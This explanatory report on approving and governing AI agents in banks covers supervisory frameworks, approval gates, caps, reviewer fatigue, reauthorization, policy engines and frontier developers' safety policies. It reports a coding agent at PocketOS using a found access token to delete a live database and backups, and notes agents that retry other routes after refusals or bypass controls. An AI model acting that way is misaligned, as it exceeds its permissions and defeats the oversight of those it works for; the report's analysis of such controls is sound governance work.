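| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Who settles 2,000 disputes tomorrow if the bank stops it today? |
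| Assurance | Testing, documentation, supplier risk, internal audit and independent challenge | Who tested the $500 cap, and when? |

Under the framework, an agent's risks are part of a bank's ordinary risks. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and doesn't require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it. A wrong refund is an operational loss, and an unlawful refusal of credit is a compliance failure, whether an employee or an agent caused it. This makes sense because the departments that already deal with such failures usually understand them best. The bank still has to make sure that one person sees the agent as a whole, because if operations, compliance and security each cover only their own part, they may miss a risk that arises from the parts in combination.

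Some components of the framework go further than most agent cards. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank may document what an agent isn't meant to do, who or what may start it, and when it requires human review or suspension. Data governance may also cover information the agent creates, including prompts, outputs and logs. The refund agent's notes on customers would therefore need rules on access and retention, even though no customer supplied the notes.

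Under the framework, a bank's resilience plans may also address agents that belong to other people and deal with the bank through its ordinary channels. Suppose 1,000 customers each tell a personal agent to recover every questionable card charge from the past year, and each agent files 80 disputes in a minute. The bank would receive 80,000 disputes, or 40 days' normal work for its own refund agent. Approving that agent for 2,000 disputes a day wouldn't prepare the bank for so many at once.

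### How the framework sorts agents by risk

The OCC suggests that classification may depend more on potential consequences, transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight than on technical sophistication. Transfer of agency is, in effect, how much of a decision or action the bank hands over to the system. An agent with higher potential consequences may warrant tighter limits on its autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and stronger plans for failure.

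Morrison Foerster's other factors include most of those a bank would already use at intake, such as reversibility and the scope of permissions. The firm adds dependence on other systems, explainability, and provenance, meaning where the system and its data came from. Operating volume matters when the bank decides how closely people should supervise an agent, but the firm does not list it as a factor for classification, so a bank that copied the list should add it.

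Under these criteria, an agent's tier can change even if its software and permissions don't. If employees stop checking the refund agent's recommendations, the agent has more agency and less oversight, so its tier should rise.

The framework ends with a method for assigning risk tiers, definitions of the tiers and a glossary. The OCC labels the method and the definitions "illustrative", so a bank can keep its own tiers, but it should be ready to explain how they reflect the consequences of failure. For example, an examiner would probably question why an agent that can refuse loans is in the bank's lowest tier.

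### Approval at more than one point

Morrison Foerster report that, under the OCC's guide, the board and senior management may identify accountable executives and use-case owners, and governance may include "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates". These gates are points that a project can't pass until someone with authority agrees.

A bank could place the refund agent's first gate before developers use real customer data, when the privacy and security teams must be satisfied. The second would come before launch, when the executive in charge of cards decides whether to accept the residual risk. Another would come before any material change, such as raising the refund limit from $50 to $500. The bank also needs a gate at retirement, when someone must confirm that the agent's credentials no longer work and that the bank has kept the records it needs.

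Gates let reviewers object before the business has spent a year on a project, and let the bank approve a small trial without implying that it will approve the full version. But each gate can delay a project. Five gates with a two-week wait at each would add ten weeks, even if no reviewer found a problem. It makes sense to require separate approvals only where the risk really changes, and to let low-risk agents pass through one gate.

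The framework adapts model risk management. Some of its existing principles may be useful for developing, validating and monitoring agents, but banks may change how often they review an agent, how much they examine and how independent the reviewers are. Relevant factors include how quickly the agent changes, how much its answers vary and whether it relies on a model that a supplier keeps updating.

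### A guide that sets no expectations

The OCC stresses that its framework places no duties on banks. PYMNTS's *OCC Releases Supervisory Framework for Bank AI Use* (2026) reports that it contains no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements. Banks don't have to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC plans to update the framework regularly as the technology and examiners' understanding of it change.

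Banks will probably study the framework anyway. Morrison Foerster points out that it shows what examiners may consider, including the consequences of automated decisions, human oversight, testing and suppliers. A compliance officer who knows the sixteen headings has good reason to prepare an answer to each before an examination. If enough banks do this, the framework could become a standard in practice.

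That might lead a bank to write sixteen short documents about an agent that summarises meetings, even though the OCC tells examiners to adjust their work to the bank's size and the importance of the use. A bank could equally do too little. Putting a lending agent in its lowest tier wouldn't break the framework, because nearly everything in the framework is something a bank "may" or "could" do. An examiner who objects needs a law, a regulation or evidence of an unsafe practice.

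### What examiners ask

Examiners were asking about AI well before the OCC published its framework. Tolomia (2026), in Quartz, relayed a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination, sometimes in writing. They ask particularly about higher-risk uses, including lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening.

Reuters's three sources, all familiar with the examinations, described the questions mainly as fact-finding, and the agencies had not required particular practices. But if a bank tells an examiner in June that employees review every refund, and its logs show in December that they approved 200 at a time, the examiner has reason to doubt the bank's other answers. Whoever prepares the answers should therefore check them against the agent's records rather than the original proposal.

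State supervisors have published more about what they might ask. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026), *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. In September 2026 their umbrella group released a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. Each state's examiners can choose whether to use these materials.

The state playbook matters most to smaller banks. The 79% figure counts banks rather than assets, and most US banks are far below SR 26-2's $30 billion threshold. A community bank with one rented customer service agent may therefore have no federal guidance written for its situation but still receive detailed questions from a state examiner. Such a bank rarely has a model validation team, but it could reasonably ask its supplier for test results, check the agent's permissions itself and keep a short record of who approved it.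 Answering the state's questions before launch would be an easy way to find out what it has missed.

### Guidance in other countries

The UK's main guidance on model risk is SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published in 2023 and which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Under SS1/23, a model's output can be qualitative, so a refund agent's proposal to accept or refuse a claim could count as model output. The PRA also wants banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that materially affect decisions. SR 26-2 does not cover those methods.

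Under SS1/23, each bank is also expected to give a senior manager overall responsibility for its model risk framework. The manager accountable for the card business remains accountable for the refund agent, so the bank has to decide what happens when the two managers disagree. Giving the business manager the right to approve the agent and the model risk manager the right to block it would keep both responsibilities clear.

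Canada's banking supervisor published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. It covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions rate each model's risk, and the model's level of autonomy can be a factor. Unlike SR 26-2, E-23 has no size threshold, but small institutions can apply it in proportion to their risks.

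The AI risk guidelines from MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, don't carry fines of their own, but MAS can consider how well an institution follows them when it assesses how risky that institution is. IMDA's framework for agents is voluntary and is meant for all kinds of companies. A bank could use the IMDA framework for practical detail, such as how to limit an agent's tools, and the MAS guidelines to decide who must oversee the work.

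The EU has no single equivalent of SR 11-7 that covers all of a bank's models. The European Central Bank's guide to internal models covers machine learning, but only in models that banks use to calculate capital. The EU relies more on binding law, mainly the AI Act for the lending agent and general rules on data protection, technology suppliers and internal governance for the refund agent.

British, Canadian and Singaporean supervisors rely largely on guidance, as US supervisors do. Unlike the others, US agencies have excluded agents from their model guidance and promised not to criticise banks merely for ignoring that guidance, whereas a British bank that disregards SS1/23 can expect its supervisor to ask why.

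### Flexible guidance or firm rules

The OCC (2026) presented the April change as part of a wider effort to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. Its case for flexibility is fairly strong. Some banks had applied SR 11-7 more rigidly than supervisors intended, and a rule written in 2024 might have required tests ill-suited to the agents of 2026. A detailed rule can also lead banks to satisfy its wording without serving its purpose. For example, if a regulator required a human to approve every payment, a bank could comply by giving one employee 2,000 approvals a day.

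Critics reply that although SR 26-2 lets banks choose their answers, they must still answer the same questions without knowing which answers are acceptable. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, predicts that examiners will ask how a bank tests and monitors its agents and who provides effective challenge. The later reports on routine examinations support the prediction that examiners would ask, but they don't show that any bank has suffered for a poor answer.

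The same article overstates the significance of GAO's opinion on SR 11-7. GAO found that the guidance was a "rule" but still described it as non-binding. The article takes that finding to mean that the guidance carried full supervisory expectations regardless of its label. The footnote about unsafe or unsound practices is a better reason to expect pressure on banks, because it lets supervisors judge a bank's choices after something has gone wrong.

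This uncertainty is harder on small banks than on large ones. A large bank can hire lawyers and former examiners to estimate what supervisors will accept. A small one may avoid useful agents or follow its supplier's advice. Both may also delay spending on controls until they know what supervisors want. Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, urges banks to build their programmes around the risk rather than the footnote. That is good advice for a bank that wants to manage its agents well, but it is less useful to a risk officer who must justify to colleagues the spending on controls that no supervisor requires.

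Flexibility is easier to defend for testing methods than for basic controls. Testing methods change quickly, so a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. But a bank needs an inventory, a named approver, a limit on irreversible actions and a way to stop the agent, whichever model the agent uses. Supervisors could require those four things and leave testing methods to banks. This would give reviewers inside a bank some outside support without reviving annual validation for every minor agent. The case for this minimum rests on reasoning, because nobody has yet shown that banks under firmer guidance have fewer failures with agents.

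### What the approval file should hold

No US supervisor prescribes an approval file for agents. A bank still needs one, because examiners will often ask about the decision months later, when the people who made it may have left. The table lists suggested contents for a file under each regime. Its examples are for the refund agent unless the lending agent is named.

| Regime | What to put in the file |
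|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | The fraud score's materiality rating, validation results and limitations, with an expiry date for any use before validation; for the agent itself, the reason it is outside the guidance and the internal policy that applies instead |
| US, OCC examiners | Permitted and forbidden uses, the risk tier and the reasons for it, the approver at each gate, test results, reliance on suppliers, and a tested plan for working without the agent |
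| US, state examiners | Much the same record, with answers to the playbook's questions where the state uses them |
| UK | The decision on whether the agent is a model, its tier, an independent validation report, and the senior managers responsible |
| Canada, from May 2027 | An inventory entry, a risk rating that considers autonomy, and evidence of review and approval |
| Singapore, from October 2027 | An inventory entry, an assessment of the agent's impact, complexity and the bank's reliance on it, and the resulting controls |
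| EU | For the lending agent, a plan to meet the AI Act's duties by December 2027; for both agents, records on data protection and supplier contracts |

Most of this evidence is the same everywhere, so an international bank should keep one main file and add what each country requires. The main file should identify the exact version of the agent that reviewers tested, including its model, instructions, tools and permissions.

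Suppose a US bank builds the refund agent in New York and later offers it to its British subsidiary. The New York file might include an explanation that the agent is outside SR 26-2, but no independent validation. If the subsidiary classes the agent as a model under SS1/23, it can't rely on that explanation and would have to commission a validation before launch. If the validators found a serious fault, the New York executive who approved the agent would also need to know, because the same fault would already be affecting customers there.

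## Setting conditions, renewing approval and stopping an agent

A company can't foresee everything an agent will do, so it attaches conditions to the approval. The conditions specify what the agent may do, how much it may spend, which actions need a person's consent, which results trigger an investigation, when the approval expires and who may stop the agent without asking anyone.

The bank's refund agent, which posts credits of up to $500 once an employee approves them, might get the conditions below. The figures are illustrative.

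| Condition | For the refund agent | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read the dispute, post a credit to the disputed card, email the customer | The bank's systems refuse anything else |
| Money and volume | $500 a credit, 100 credits an hour | The payment system holds further credits |
| Consent | An employee approves each credit | The payment system refuses unapproved credits |
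| Monitoring thresholds | The bank reverses more than 1% of a week's credits, or reviewers miss more than a fifth of planted errors | The agent may only recommend credits until the owner has explained the cause |
| Expiry | Six months after launch | The agent's credentials stop working |
| Stopping | Any duty manager in card disputes, or security | The agent stops at once, and only the approver can restart it |

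The bank should decide before launch what happens when each threshold is crossed. Otherwise the owner can argue after a bad week that the figures are a blip. An expiry date is useful because an agent that everyone has forgotten will stop when its approval lapses, rather than keep running.

A duty manager may hesitate to stop the agent if doing so will make 2,000 customers wait. The approval can therefore allow a partial stop, in which the agent loses its permission to post credits but still summarises disputes for employees. The approval should also specify what happens to queued credits, since the manager will usually want to cancel them.

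### How far a cap limits the loss

The agent can lose at most its hourly cap multiplied by the hours it runs before someone stops it. A cap of 100 credits an hour, at $500 a credit, allows a loss of $50,000 an hour. That comes to $100,000 if detection takes two hours, or $500,000 if the fault starts in the evening and nobody looks for ten hours. Halving the detection time reduces the maximum loss as much as halving the cap, and it doesn't slow the agent on ordinary days.

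The cap has to fit the work. Spread over 24 hours, 2,000 disputes come to about 83 an hour, so a cap of 100 an hour rarely interferes. To finish them in an eight-hour day, the bank would need a cap of at least 250 an hour and would risk $125,000 an hour.

A limit in dollars can be much tighter than a limit on the number of credits. If the average credit is $80, a normal hour costs the bank about $6,600. A cap of $15,000 an hour would leave room for busy periods and reduce the two-hour loss from $100,000 to $30,000. But the agent would reach the cap on the day an airline collapses, when many customers have valid claims, so someone with authority to raise the cap for a day should be on duty.

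### When human approval becomes a formality

Checking all 2,000 disputes at two minutes each takes about 67 hours a day, or nine reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Two minutes is half the time the bank would allow for a proper check. Each reviewer would decide about 220 cases a day and reach the fiftieth in under two hours.

Recent evidence suggests that few people stay careful for that long. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and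 about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

If the bank's reviewers did no better, and 1% of the proposed credits were wrong, they would stop about three of the 20 wrong credits a day. They might do better, because checking disputes is their job, whereas the testers were in the middle of other work and had no real project to protect. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was introducing an automated check to replace most of these requests. Still, the decline over long sessions is a reason for concern about having an employee approve hundreds of similar credits.

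*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. All the reports were of failures, so they can't show how often review succeeds.

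Asking people to write rules in advance may not help if the rules still require them to decide on individual actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users set standing rules, including "ask me" rules for some actions. The design blocked less overreach than ordinary human approval did. Users had approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and still took place.

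Review has become a formality when reviewers lack the time or information to find an error, or when a refusal changes nothing. Agents often try another route after a refusal. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) could no longer tell, after several refusals, whether the agent was keeping to the limit those refusals were meant to enforce. A reviewer who refuses a $400 credit should block the agent from the whole claim, so that it can't propose two credits of $200 instead.

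The bank can ask people to make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those users surely just wanted something different, but they were reading the plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, likewise suggests that agents should first confirm a task's goal and scope, then take low-risk actions alone and ask about risky ones. If a tenth of disputes exceed $200 and only those need consent, reviewers have 200 cases a day. At four minutes each, that is about 13 hours of work, enough for two people. The agent would then issue the smaller credits autonomously, so the bank would have to approve it for that level of autonomy.

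An automated check can take over part of the work. In the same experiment, Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only six that the check had allowed, so adding their reviews would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point. But the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that users of commercial agents may have little or no control over such automated reviewers. A bank that relies on one should test and approve it as part of the agent.

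### Changes that require a new approval

Reauthorization is a new approval required when the agent, its permissions or its use changes. Teams would stop reporting small changes if every change required a full review, so the response should depend on what changed.

| Change | Example for the refund agent | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier releases a new model | Rerun a fixed set of disputes and compare each verdict |
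| Instructions or arrangement of agents | A second agent now summarises the claim first | The same, and the owner confirms any change in refund policy |
| Tools | The agent can search loan records | Security and privacy review |
| Permissions | The limit rises from $500 to $1,000 | A new risk tier, and a new signature from whoever accepts the risk |
| Purpose | The agent starts handling disputed loan payments | Full approval |
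| Volume | Disputes rise from 2,000 to 4,000 a day | Recalculate the possible loss and the number of reviewers |

Software can detect some of these changes. Kaptein and colleagues propose that when a company registers an agent, software computes a hash of the agent's definition, a short code that almost any edit to the definition would change. Before each task, the software recomputes the hash and rejects the agent if the hash has changed, so an edited prompt or an added tool forces a new registration. The method can't detect when a supplier changes a model but keeps its name, and it doesn't measure volume.

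### Four studies of repeatable decisions

Han makes the most direct argument for reauthorizing an agent after a change. In work on financial agents, Han examines whether a company can still justify a decision months later. Han defines the Verifiability Gap as the amount by which the verification an agent's authority requires exceeds the verification the company's remaining evidence allows. The gap is zero if the evidence is sufficient. A bank can close it by keeping better records or giving the agent less authority. Han's four studies examine how the gap arises but don't measure it for any real decision.

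One study gave the same 32 constructed cases to four releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release reached the same usual verdicts as the first. The third changed three verdicts, always towards caution, such as from "buy" to "hold". The fourth changed verdicts on different cases. Anthropic had also withdrawn the setting that reduces randomness, which an auditor would want for replaying an old decision.

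Another study varied the number of agents working on a case from one to 50. With a small model, a chain of five agents gave its most common verdict in 75% of runs, and a chain of 40 did so in 87.5%. The longer chain looked more reliable because it had nearly stopped distinguishing between cases. It escalated all eight money-laundering alerts, some of which a single agent had cleared.

Han then removed the agents and tested a simple statistical credit score. The updated version used the same formula and thresholds but learned from 7,745 past records instead of 5,808. On 1,937 other applicants, the two versions were almost equally accurate overall, but 23 decisions changed, all for applicants already close to a threshold. One applicant's estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the 0.55 threshold for refusal. The old version refused the applicant, and the new one referred the case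 to a person. If the bank had kept only the new version, it could not have reproduced the refusal, and the new version's explanation would have been for a different decision.

In the last study, a small language model assessed 32 of the same real applications. With randomness switched off, it repeated every decision and record exactly, but it also approved all 32 applicants, including 12 who had been refused under the old credit score. With 50 agents and randomness on, the same model refused 30 of the 32. A bank that monitors only consistency would pass a system that approves everybody, so its test cases need to include some applications that the agent should clearly refuse.

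### Renewal by event or by calendar

Han concludes that changes to the model, the arrangement of agents or the evidence a firm keeps should trigger reauthorization, and that periodic review is insufficient. The studies show that a routine update can change individual decisions while average accuracy stays the same, but they don't compare a firm that reviews after each change with one that reviews once a year. A case-by-case comparison revealed the credit score's 23 changed decisions. A review that looked only at average accuracy would have missed them, whenever it took place.

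Some failures have no triggering event. The model that approved everyone did so from the start, employees stop reading gradually, and fraudsters can change their methods without the bank knowing. An event also can't trigger a response if the bank doesn't hear about it, as when a supplier changes a model without notice. Han warns that this could happen but found no case of it.

Fully reauthorizing an agent after every update would take a lot of time. Four releases in 185 days means a new one about every two months. If each review took four weeks, the agent would spend almost half the year under review.

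Using both is probably better. A change triggers the tests relevant to it, and the expiry date triggers a full review even if nothing seems to have changed. Between reviews, the bank can rerun the same 200 disputes every week. If an unannounced update changed 1.2% of verdicts, as in the credit study, there would be about a 91% chance of at least one of the 200 changing. The bank first needs to know how many verdicts vary from run to run without an update, or it will raise a false alarm every week.

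For important decisions, Han also proposes that firms keep the old version of the system with its settings, inputs and thresholds. A bank can do that with a model it runs itself. If a supplier won't provide the old version, Han says the firm can either run a model locally or give the agent less authority.

### Conditions that software enforces

A condition in a policy document depends on someone remembering it. Kaptein and colleagues describe a "policy engine", software that stands between the agent and its tools and checks each action before it happens. The check is based on the agent's identity, what it has done so far in the task, its proposed action, and relevant facts about other agents.

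Suppose the refund agent has read the files of two customers and now tries to send an email. Unlike ordinary access control, the policy engine takes the earlier reading into account, so it can block this email while allowing others. It doesn't need to process the whole history each time, because a short, updated record is enough, with facts such as the most sensitive data the agent has read and whether an employee has approved the credit.

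Each rule gives a probability between 0 and 1 that the action would break it. The engine combines them as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, the chance that the action breaks at least one rule. If one rule gives 0.5 and another 0.2, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6. The company sets the scores at which the engine blocks the action or refers it to a person. The formula treats the rules as independent, so two rules that detect the same problem count it twice. Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to give a plain 0 or 1, which avoids this difficulty. Their paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and lists calibrating the probabilities as an open problem.

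The engine works only if every action has to pass through it. A company that rents an agent from a supplier may receive only logs, which show a violation after it has happened. An agent that can write code may bypass the engine by calling a tool directly or finding another way in, as happened at PocketOS, a small company whose platform serves car rental firms. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a coding agent that was doing a routine task in a test environment there in April 2026 when a login failed. The agent searched an unrelated file, found an access token, and used it to delete the live database and its backups. Thirty hours later, the company's founder was still restoring service. The database system itself would have to enforce a rule against deleting live data, so that the rule applies to whoever holds the token.

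Software can also count an agent's blocked actions. Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking its user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A refund agent that tries three times to credit the wrong card is either faulty or under attack, and the bank could have it stop then. Anthropic's check is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, and companies can add others.

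### Algorithmic trading as a precedent

For many years, investment firms have let software trade without asking a person first, and EU law regulates how they approve that software. The rules, known as RTS 6, are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016). Britain kept them after leaving the EU, in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

| RTS 6 | Equivalent for the refund agent |
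|---|---|
| A person designated by senior management authorises each deployment and substantial update | One named approver |
| The firm sets limits on prices, values, order numbers and markets before deployment | Caps on credits, in number and dollars |
| A designated person reviews any material change first, in proportion to its size | The graded responses to each kind of change |
| Records show who made each change, who approved it, when, and what it was | A change log linked to the approval |
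| After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated employee re-enables it | An automatic stop after unusual activity |
| Alerts appear within five seconds of the event | Alerts to the duty manager |
| The firm can immediately cancel any or all orders not yet executed | Cancelling all credits in the queue |

The last of these is the "kill functionality". To use it, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, much as a bank needs a separate identity for each agent. RTS 6 also lets a firm send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. A bank could apply the same rule to a valid $700 refund.

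RTS 6 requires renewal both after changes, which need a review, and every year, when the risk function validates the algorithms, the limits and the approval process. As part of the annual validation, the firm tests its systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

The analogy has limits. Software can easily recognise an order that is too large, because every order has a price and a quantity, but it can't so easily recognise an email that promises too much. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, but a firm can usually sell what it bought by mistake, whereas a bank can't take back a leaked customer record. RTS 6 is good evidence that a regulator can require named approval, preset limits and an emergency stop for fast automated systems, though it doesn't show how many losses those rules have prevented.

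### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US broker Knight Capital lacked several of these controls on August 1, 2012, when a faulty update led to a loss of more than $460 million. Its regulator, the SEC, described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and no written procedure required a second person to check. The missed server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software used the same switch that had once activated it. When trading opened, the server kept sending orders for customer trades that were already complete. The system made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes.

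Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no software linked that limit to the flow of orders, so the positions grew to billions of dollars. The screen staff used to monitor them gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. An internal system sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to repair it while it was trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers fail too.

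An agent's approval could fail in the same ways. The $100,000 estimate for the refund agent can't be relied on if the cap exists only in the approval file. The duty manager also needs permission to stop the agent before looking for the cause.

### What Amazon changed after two incidents

Companies seldom publish how an incident with an agent changed their approval rules. Amazon has partly done so, though it disputes that AI was to blame.

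In December 2025 an Amazon Web Services tool that customers use to track their cloud spending went down in one of the company's 39 regions. The Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to The Decoder, the newspaper reported that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would for such changes. Amazon attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role, which it says could have happened with any tool or by hand. It nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

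The two accounts differ on whether the engineer or the agent made the mistake, but both support requiring peer review for access to live systems. In each account, someone or something had too much access and no second person was there to stop the mistake.

The second case is Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour checkout failure. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Amazon's position that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A senior vice president told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes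 a temporary tightening of controls.

It is unclear how much the rules changed. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon disputes that every such change needs senior approval. The agent in this incident only gave advice, so a company that applies strict conditions only to agents with permission to act would have reviewed it lightly. Leaving a person to decide whether to follow the advice did not prevent the incident.

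### What internal audit should sample

Before Knight's loss, its compliance staff listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. Employees disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or just to note that they existed. Auditors of agent approvals can avoid these problems by triggering the controls.

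| What to sample | What to test |
|---|---|
| Agents, taken from the access logs of live systems | Whether each has an approval, and whether its tools and limits match it |
| Changes since the last audit | Whether someone approved each one before it took effect |
| Caps | Whether a copy of the payment system holds the 101st credit in an hour |
| Human approvals | How long reviewers took, what they could see, and whether an experienced employee would agree |
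| Stops | How long an unannounced drill takes on a night shift |
| Exceptions | Who signed them, and whether temporary ones have ended |
| Refused and expired agents | Whether any still have working credentials |
| Decisions made before the last model update | Whether the bank can still explain them from its records |

Auditors should pick agents from access logs because an inventory omits the ones that nobody registered. They should examine every high-risk agent and a random sample of the rest. Suppose a bank has 200 low-risk agents and a tenth of them have changed without a new approval. A random sample of 25 has about a 93% chance of including at least one changed agent. If only 2% have changed, the chance falls to about 40%, so a clean sample of 25 is weak evidence that the process works. When auditors find an unapproved change, they should ask why no trigger caught it and look for other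 agents with the same gap. In October 2011, Knight's automated trading lost nearly $7.5 million after a desk used test data by mistake. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, and one of them sent such orders ten months later.

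## How AI developers approve their own agents

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, also run them as agents on their own systems, often before customers can use them. A coding agent at one of these companies may have access to research code, computing clusters and other unreleased models. These companies publish more than most firms about who makes deployment decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first three to adopt one.

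The policies mainly address rare, extreme harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm from an agent deleting a customer database would fall far below that level, so a developer still needs ordinary deployment approvals for most of what its agents do.

### OpenAI's advisers and chief executive

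Under OpenAI's framework, staff first test whether a model has dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, which judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, more testing, or stronger safeguards.

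The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group has a right to be consulted but cannot block a decision. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", because leadership may decide without it. Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. Members who depend on leadership for reappointment are poorly placed to challenge it effectively.

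OpenAI's advisory group has some influence. It decides whether the framework applies in ambiguous cases, and OpenAI documents the group's recommendations and reasons. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, so they may find out if the chief executive overrules the group.

The framework covers an agent that OpenAI deploys only internally if the agent is "significant" and substantially extends what AI can do. The required safeguards depend on the type of capability. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model rated High only for speeding up AI research needs stronger security controls, but the table of thresholds adds no similar condition for internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets the requirements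 in much the same way. The missing condition is surprising because a model that speeds up AI research is especially useful inside an AI company.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to have a Responsible Scaling Officer and let staff report breaches to that officer anonymously. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. Requiring two people to agree is a slightly stronger check than requiring one, but both were senior figures in the same company.

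Anthropic replaced much of that policy in February 2026. The version in force since July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), relies heavily on Risk Reports, which outside reviewers may examine. The main check on management is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. Since April, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. An external review means that management isn't the only judge of its own evidence, although the power to request one doesn't let the trust veto an agent.

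Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, sets capability levels at which models need extra protection. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published terms, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A body whose approval is necessary has more formal power than OpenAI's advisers, though its independence depends on who sits on it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new version overall but calls its governance section "thin" and says it relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

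The previous version, from September 2025, had already expanded oversight of internal deployments, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with outside reviewers for some Risk Reports | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 version | An internal governance body |
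| Who can check or overrule | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee | The board; the trust can request outside review | Mainly people inside the company |
| Internal use | Covers significant new agents, with uneven safeguards | California law requires a framework that addresses it | Expanded oversight since 2025 |

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. It must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that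 could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and update directors on those reports at least quarterly. But the law lets each company decide who approves an agent. A developer could let its chief executive make every decision alone and still comply, provided it published that arrangement and followed it.

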